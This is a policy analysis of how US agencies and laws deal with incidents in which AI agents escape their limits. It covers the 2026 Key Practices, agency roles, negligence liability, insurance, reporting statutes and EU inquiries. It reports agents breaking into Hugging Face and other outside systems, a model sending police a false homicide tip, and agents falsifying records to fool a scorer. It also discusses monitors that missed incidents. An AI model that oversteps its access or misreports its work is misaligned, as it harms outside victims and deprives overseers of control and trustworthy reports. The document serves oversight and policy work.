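CISA knows the potential victims better than NIST does. It also runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which companies, federal agencies and foreign governments plan for cyberattacks and share information about them. If an AI agent at one company broke into several hospitals, CISA would be the most likely of the three agencies to know whom to call at each hospital.

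### From the first exercises to the Key Practices

CISA was the first of the three to practise for AI incidents with industry. Before it published its AI playbook in January 2025, it ran two tabletop exercises with companies, federal agencies and international partners. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure firms that were adopting AI tested a draft of the playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, including to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and find out what they and the government need to tell each other.

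CISA wanted the exercises to cover more than conventional cybersecurity incidents, but still framed them around cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system. An exercise based on the Key Practices would need a different scenario, in which a developer discovers that its own agent is the intruder and has to tell a victim who doesn't know about the intrusion. Senior managers should take part too. According to Johnson, the October guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks.

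In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on the government to encourage the public and private sectors to include AI in their existing response plans, so that a failing AI system does as little damage as possible to critical services. Raunak and Cihon quote this passage on incident response in their slides for the May workshop. The plan gave NIST, including its AI centre, the lead in working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities for incident response teams.

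The plan's example of a technical capability is a "fly-away kit", a set of equipment that a team can take to the site of an incident. For an AI incident, a useful kit might include a computer that can run an openly available language model. Hugging Face needed such a model in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

The Key Practices provide some of the best practices the plan called for, but not equipment or trained teams. NIST's November 2 bulletin doesn't list equipment kits among the key areas for future work.

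On May 1, 2026, CISA and the NSA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring called it the first joint guidance on securing agentic AI (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). According to TechInformed, the guidance warns organisations that use agents not to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advises starting with low-risk tasks before allowing more autonomy.

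The AI vendor TinyFish quotes the guidance's central advice, which is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Reversibility means being able to undo what an agent has done. For example, a company might let an agent draft payments during the day but send them only in the evening, after a person has reviewed them. Payments go out a few hours later, but the company can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves.

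By October, CISA and the NSA were telling organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The October document is for a different audience, which includes developers who test models' hacking skills and so can't just begin with harmless tasks. But the summer's incidents had also made unexpected behaviour much less hypothetical.

### NIST's workshop and its report

NIST held its workshop on AI incident management on May 14. In the invitation, it had promised participants a high-level roadmap for standards on AI incident response. The workshop came two days after an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents on the company's package server, too early for anyone there to know what the note would lead to.

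The workshop included presentations from industry and civil society and a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved. Participants then split into groups to discuss which existing guides work and where they fail. In the speakers' abstracts (NIST, 2026), Saul argued that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their response plans. But he considered the established stages of incident response proven, and the Key Practices likewise add to existing methods.

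Under the roadmap, NIST planned to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm. Control incidents fit neither part exactly, because they can happen without an attacker and may harm nobody. The October document was probably more a response to the summer's events than a scheduled product of the roadmap, although some of the preparation had been done at the workshop.

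NIST announced the workshop report, Internal Report 8621 (IR 8621), in its November 2 bulletin. The report came out after the Key Practices. According to the bulletin, the report gives participants' views on current practice, existing guidelines, gaps in preparedness and the division of responsibilities.

Besides updating SP 800-61, NIST's planned work includes monitoring and collecting evidence. The Key Practices already cover both in practices 3 to 5, which suggests that NIST regards those practices as a first attempt. NIST also plans to clarify who is responsible for what, which matters for reporting. If a bank's agent breaks into another company, a complete report needs information from both the bank, which knows what task it set, and the developer, which knows how the model behaves.

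### The NSA's wider call for adoption

On October 20, the NSA called on all organisations that use AI, not only developers and evaluators, to adopt the practices. This wide scope makes sense because the agency serves military units and defence contractors, most of which will use agents that somebody else built. A text only for developers would not cover most of them.

The May guidance is the better place for those users to start. A contractor that rents an agent to sort maintenance records can use the guidance to decide which records the agent may see. It can then use the Key Practices to plan who will notice if the agent goes beyond those records, who can stop it and whom to tell. The contractor would also need the developer's help with anything that depends on the model itself, so it should ask for that help in its contract.

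### CAISSI's leadership and the White House

CAISSI helped write the practices during a year of turnover in its leadership. In April, its director lost the job within days of being hired. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported the resignation on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

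The White House has meanwhile become more involved. On October 12, four days before the Key Practices came out, Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

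Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the same two men to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, which would have been around the time the director lost his job. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

On November 8, the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports agree on the direction of the change, but neither confirms that all three officials have moved. If the arrangement is informal, CAISSI may formally remain part of the Commerce Department while taking direction from the White House.

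Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions and officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

Both effects are possible, and they would affect incident reports in opposite ways. A warning that an agent is attacking power companies would reach decision-makers sooner if the centre's leaders worked beside them. But the White House also wants to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it might not welcome a report of a serious failure at a leading American company. A centre with a permanent director and a published rule on how it handles reports would be better able to resist pressure to downplay one.

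CAISSI has also stopped publishing its safety assessments of particular AI systems. In August, Congress began asking why. The centre can still publish guidance, as the Key Practices show, but reports from companies would be much less useful if the government kept the lessons from them to itself.

### Whether the agencies could handle incident reports

In slides that NIST published from its workshop, the Frontier Model Forum defined incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. Of the three agencies, CISA is the strongest candidate to be that body, because it already collects reports of cyber incidents and runs a 24-hour operations centre. It has less experience with models that act on their own, so it would need CAISI to interpret many of the reports.

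Some control incidents also fall outside CISA's usual work. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police needed to know quickly that the tip was false, but the model didn't need to break into anything to send it, and there was no computer flaw for CISA to warn others about. A reporting office would have to accept such cases too, or its records would give a misleading picture of what agents do.

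CAISSI would be better at explaining why an agent behaved as it did, but it is small. The government allocates it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Keeping two people on duty at all hours to take calls would require about ten employees, allowing for holidays, which would use a quarter of the budget. It therefore makes more sense for CISA to take the first call.

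The analysis could take even more time. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days, a total of 18 working days, for a limited look at one incident. If companies reported 200 incidents in a year, giving each the same attention would take 3,600 working days, or roughly 16 people working full time. If CAISSI studied only the 20 most serious this way, it would need fewer than two people. The centre could therefore do useful work with its present budget if it could tell early which reports matter, but there is currently no shared severity scale to help it do so.

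*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes guidance to CISA's staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. If serious control incidents are among those risks, a report of one would have a set route to someone with authority, which the early warnings at OpenAI lacked.

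The White House has also created another recipient for incident disclosures. In early October, President Trump named four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Anthropic contacted the force when it disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems, and separately told the State Department about the false visa applications.

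That disclosure shows why companies might hesitate. The same day, the force issued a statement calling the use of the systems "fraudulent" and warning all AI companies that it would not tolerate delays. It had some reason to complain, since Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and disclosed them in the second week of October. But Anthropic had found and reported the incidents itself, and another company could conclude from the response that it is safer not to look too closely for its own.

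Companies might report more frankly to technical staff at CISA or CAISSI than to a political body, provided they trust the staff not to pass every detail to the White House. CAISSI's new reporting line makes it harder for its staff to promise that. CISA could make its own promise more credible by publishing who will see a report and what they may use it for.

The three agencies could divide the work without a new law. CISA would take the first report and warn victims, and NIST's CAISI would study the agent's transcripts. The NSA would join if there were signs of a foreign attacker or if the agent had reached a national security system. They would need to agree in advance on who decides unclear cases, because an agent that breaks into both a defence contractor and a hospital falls to both the NSA and CISA.

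Congress would have to fund any additional staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more funding and support. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology asked Congress to "shore up our institutions" against AI-enabled cyber risks, basing his appeal on three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage (Leiserson 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). He made the request in testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees, which his institute posted on December 2. For control incidents, the cheapest improvement would probably be to hire a few more CAISSI analysts who can read agents' transcripts, since CISA already has staff to take calls.

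## What legal force voluntary practices have

Ignoring all ten of the Key Practices is not illegal, and none of the three agencies can fine a company for it. Voluntary guidance can still become binding. Judges may consult it when deciding whether a company was careful enough, customers and insurers can write it into their terms, and a company can commit itself by telling the public that it follows the guidance.

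Lawyers have so far written more about the summer's incidents than about the Key Practices. But their articles discuss what precautions the law expects from a company whose agents may do things it never asked for, and the answer will largely decide the document's legal weight. Before the practices came out, Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicted that companies using advanced agents would be more widely expected to have reasonable protective measures, because people would come to see break-ins by agents as foreseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warned that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If either prediction is correct, a government list of safeguards becomes more useful to somebody suing an AI company.

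### Evidence of reasonable care

No US federal law sets a minimum standard of information security for all industries. According to CISO2CISO's *A guide to Defining Reasonable Cybersecurity* (2024), lawsuits over data breaches therefore often rely on negligence under state common law. The victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the loss.

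Guidance matters mostly for the second step. Courts consider what others in the industry do, but they can require more. In the 1932 case *T.J. Hooper*, tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed reasonable care as an inequality, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

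Suppose a monitored gateway for a test network costs $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. If an escape would do $10 million of damage to outsiders, the gateway prevents an average of $400,000 of damage a year, twice its cost. A developer that did without one would look careless. The Key Practices could help a victim argue this because item 1.8 tells developers to expect agents to exploit weaknesses frequently. After October 2026, a developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

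A developer could argue in response that it achieved the same protection in another way, because the practices are voluntary and NIST, NSA and CISA describe them as a guide to "emerging approaches". A developer that followed all ten practices could also use the document in its own defence, as good evidence of care, though not proof.

The practices are weaker evidence about the summer's incidents because the agencies published them in October, too late for a company to have followed them in July. A victim would do better to cite the older guidance that the practices build on, such as CSF 2.0 from 2024. Least privilege and network monitoring were established precautions long before an agent attacked Hugging Face.

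California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how a court approaches these questions. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on November 16 and called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab faces (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). That reply may not help much, because if every lab has the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. The tug owner also lost even though most of his competitors had no radios either.

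A court in this or a later case could compare a developer's controls with the Key Practices, but for now that is only foreseen.

Negligence law also has limits that guidance can't remove. Many state courts refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so a victim that only had to replace its passwords may recover nothing. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of agents harming outsiders, negligence may be the wrong framework for compensating them. A developer might follow every practice and still have one agent in 10,000 escape, and the victim would bear the cost. The usual alternative is strict liability, under which someone who stores explosives pays for the damage however careful they were. Under that rule, following the Key Practices would reduce accidents but would not be a defence.

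### Contracts, government purchasing and insurance

A contract can turn any text into a duty between the parties. A bank that rents an agent could require the developer to report control incidents within a day, and could sue for breach of contract if the developer didn't, without having to prove carelessness. In *Preparing for AI incidents*, Hengesbaugh (2026) recommends that companies start including AI incident response in their supplier agreements and reviewing it when they buy other companies. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote this three days after the Key Practices came out but based the advice on the Coalition for Secure AI's framework. Companies could use the Key Practices in the same way, though this too is only a prediction.

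The federal government can do the same with its own purchases. A CISA playbook (2024) quotes a Biden-era presidential objective of using grants, loans and procurement to "require or encourage" operators of critical infrastructure to meet minimum security requirements. Defence contracts require contractors that handle certain sensitive information to apply NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which binds no private company by itself. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud suit. The NSA has already urged the defence industry to adopt the Key Practices, so defence contracts are a likely place for them to become compulsory first.

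Insurers have less authority than a government, but they can refuse to pay claims. Readiness Authority's *Conditions Precedent* explains that a condition precedent in a cyber insurance policy is something the customer must do before the insurer owes anything. An insurer could make regular drills such a condition, and a company that skipped them might lose its cover even for an incident that drills would not have prevented.

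Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora told Hinton (2026), in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, that insurers are adding questions about companies' rules for using AI, their inventories of AI systems and how they evaluate the risks. Tevora sells help with these matters, so it has an interest in the trend. Many companies would struggle if insurers asked about drills. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey by the professional association ISACA of more than 1,800 security professionals, of whom 64% said they had never rehearsed an AI incident and 8% said they did so regularly.

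These questions concern AI in general, and a requirement to follow the Key Practices is so far only a prediction. Insurance would probably have more effect on businesses that use agents than on the largest developers, which can afford to cover many losses themselves.

### A company's own promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) examines 47 cases in which the FTC applied this power to computer security. If a developer advertises that it follows the Key Practices and then runs an evaluation without monitoring, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The practices would then bind the developer because it had claimed to follow them.

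The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported its demands for documents on October 15 in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they did. It sent the demands on October 14, two days before the Key Practices came out, so the companies' promises about the Key Practices can't have prompted them.

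This route creates legal risk for a company that announces it follows the practices, though the company could get most of the safety benefit by following them without saying so. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise their clients to say as little as possible, and then outsiders couldn't tell who follows the practices.

### Statutes that refer to standards

Some state laws give a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several recognised frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A Texas AI law, in effect since January 2026, provides a defence for companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Neither law names the Key Practices, but a company that applies them would be doing some of what the Cybersecurity Framework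 recommends, because many of the items cite that framework's outcomes.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, offers the most direct way for the October Key Practices to become binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and to comply with what they publish. Lawyers could argue over whether guidance written by three agencies counts as any of these. But if a developer chooses to include the Key Practices in its framework, California can penalise it for not following them.

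The safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments by AI companies to test for dangerous abilities and act on the results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) found that governments were converging on these frameworks in the European Union's code of practice and in recent US state laws. The Key Practices could follow the same course, and companies that adopt them early would have some influence over what a later law requires.

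### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

Special rules are needed for a company whose agents break into a stranger's servers because hacking laws punish people who mean to do it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. An agent isn't a person in law, and its operator may only learn of the break-in days later.

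This is being tested in a lawsuit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI on September 29 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission", and on a section of the state's civil code, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

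Taking away that defence does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST also argues that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Staff had seen agents get around restrictions in May and June, but OpenAI realised only on July 20 that agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. The suit may depend on whether the court requires knowledge of that intrusion or only of the agents' earlier misbehaviour.

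Under the agencies' definition, a company that records a break-in as a control incident is recording that it did not direct the agent, which helps it against a charge of intentional hacking. It is also recording that the agent got past its limits, which helps a victim who sues for negligence. If the company discovers the break-in and lets the agent continue, the record no longer helps it against the hacking charge, so a quick shutdown protects the company as well as the victim.

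### Binding duties to report

Some laws already require companies to report certain AI or cyber incidents, or soon will. In the table, "frontier" developers are those that train the most powerful models.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | In force |
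| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Federal, CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | No fine of its own, but CISA can issue a subpoena and the government can go to court | CISA has not issued the final rule |
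| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) leaves the details to a rule by CISA. The European code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Key Practices lack the defined legal role that the EU gave its code from the start.

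For a developer with $40 billion in yearly sales, a penalty of 3% of sales would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.0025% of sales. California's penalty could matter to such a company mainly because of the bad publicity.

### One break-in under each law

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model. On a Monday, an agent finds a password online, logs in to a Dutch parcel company's system and copies 40,000 customers' addresses. The developer notices within the hour and stops it. Nobody is injured and no deliveries are delayed.

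This is clearly a control incident, and practice 9 recommends notifying the government. Whether the developer has to tell anyone is much less clear.

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of those three fits the parcel case. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

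The parcel agent used a password and hid nothing, so the developer would probably not have to report the incident. If the agent had also altered its logs, the developer would still have to decide whether one stolen address list shows a greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so the answer would be the same there.

Arnold and Llerena applied the same test to the Hugging Face attack in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They could not tell then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding in August that some agents had falsified their records makes deception easier to show, although the agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than a security monitor. The increased risk of catastrophe remains the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer often can't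 know whether an event meets these conditions without investigating it, even though reports are meant to start investigations.

CIRCIA would not apply to a Dutch parcel company. An American company in a critical sector would have to report the incident only if it was substantial, and a copied address list might not qualify. The developer, which knows the most about the agent, would have no duty to report under CIRCIA unless its own systems also met the reporting criteria.

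Europe's rules are the most likely to require a report. The AI Act treats an incident as serious if it leads to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. The code of practice also gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If this breach counts as serious, the developer's report would be due by Saturday. But the developer's duty to report depends on whether the AI Act covers an agent under test, which is now in dispute. The parcel company would normally also have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours.

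### The European inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin the same day that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

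*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

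The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers this exemption decisive. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development, and thinks the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

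An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to regulate escapes, but it doesn't establish whether the Act already covers them.

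The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended use, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition. OpenAI would also have trouble claiming the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol if European customers could already use it when the July test ran, because the exemption is for testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission's position is weakest on the other model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

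Constantin notes that the Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and limit the dangers of those models. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also argue that an escape is evidence that a developer assessed its risks badly, though Scannell's objection would still apply if the assessment concerned only an unreleased model.

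### The case for keeping the practices voluntary

The methods are new, and some don't work yet. Anthropic's new monitors, for example, would have missed one of the company's own incidents. A law passed in October might have required every developer to install similar monitors, and developers would then have spent money on compliance that could have gone toward better ones. Agencies can also revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

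Terms such as "significant" and "highly capable" would also need definitions before anyone could enforce the practices. A company can use its own judgment about what such terms mean when it follows the practices voluntarily, but it shouldn't be fined for misreading them.

The threat of penalties could also make companies less willing to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider duties, acknowledge that companies will carry out fewer or less rigorous risk assessments if a law requires reports only from companies that do them.

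### The case for making them mandatory

Under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose the most face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Arnold and Llerena warned of this in July, and events this autumn have largely confirmed it. The European requests and the lawsuits concern incidents that the companies described publicly themselves, although Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's. A company that disclosed nothing has had much less to explain. A general duty to report would remove most of this disadvantage, because companies that stayed silent would also face a risk.

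Governments also need information that companies have little reason to volunteer. Developers often run models internally that are more capable than any on sale and have fewer safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that advisers on the Commission's Scientific Panel worry that many incidents go unreported. According to the think tank The Future Society (2026), the main points of the 2025 Athens Roundtable on AI incidents included that enforcement is largely absent and that effective incentives for disclosure are hard to design.

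Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that change what the government or the public knows about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, they suggest letting companies send a simple notice first and a full account once they have dealt with the incident. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports, with some of the data anonymised and combined. Regulators would need the power to adjust the rules as they learn, and to investigate when a report leaves out something important.

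The arguments on the two sides mostly concern different practices. Practices 1 to 7 deal with controls, monitors and restarts, so changing technology is a good reason not to write them into law. That argument is weak for practices 8 and 9, the notices to victims and government, because a victim needs to know about a break-in whatever method the developer uses to prevent the next one. A sensible law would make these notices compulsory and leave the technical measures as guidance. The notices would take little work, since the developer in the parcel case could write both in an afternoon. The law would need a narrower trigger than the agencies' definition, perhaps any control incident in which an agent enters an outsider's system or affects an outsider's property.
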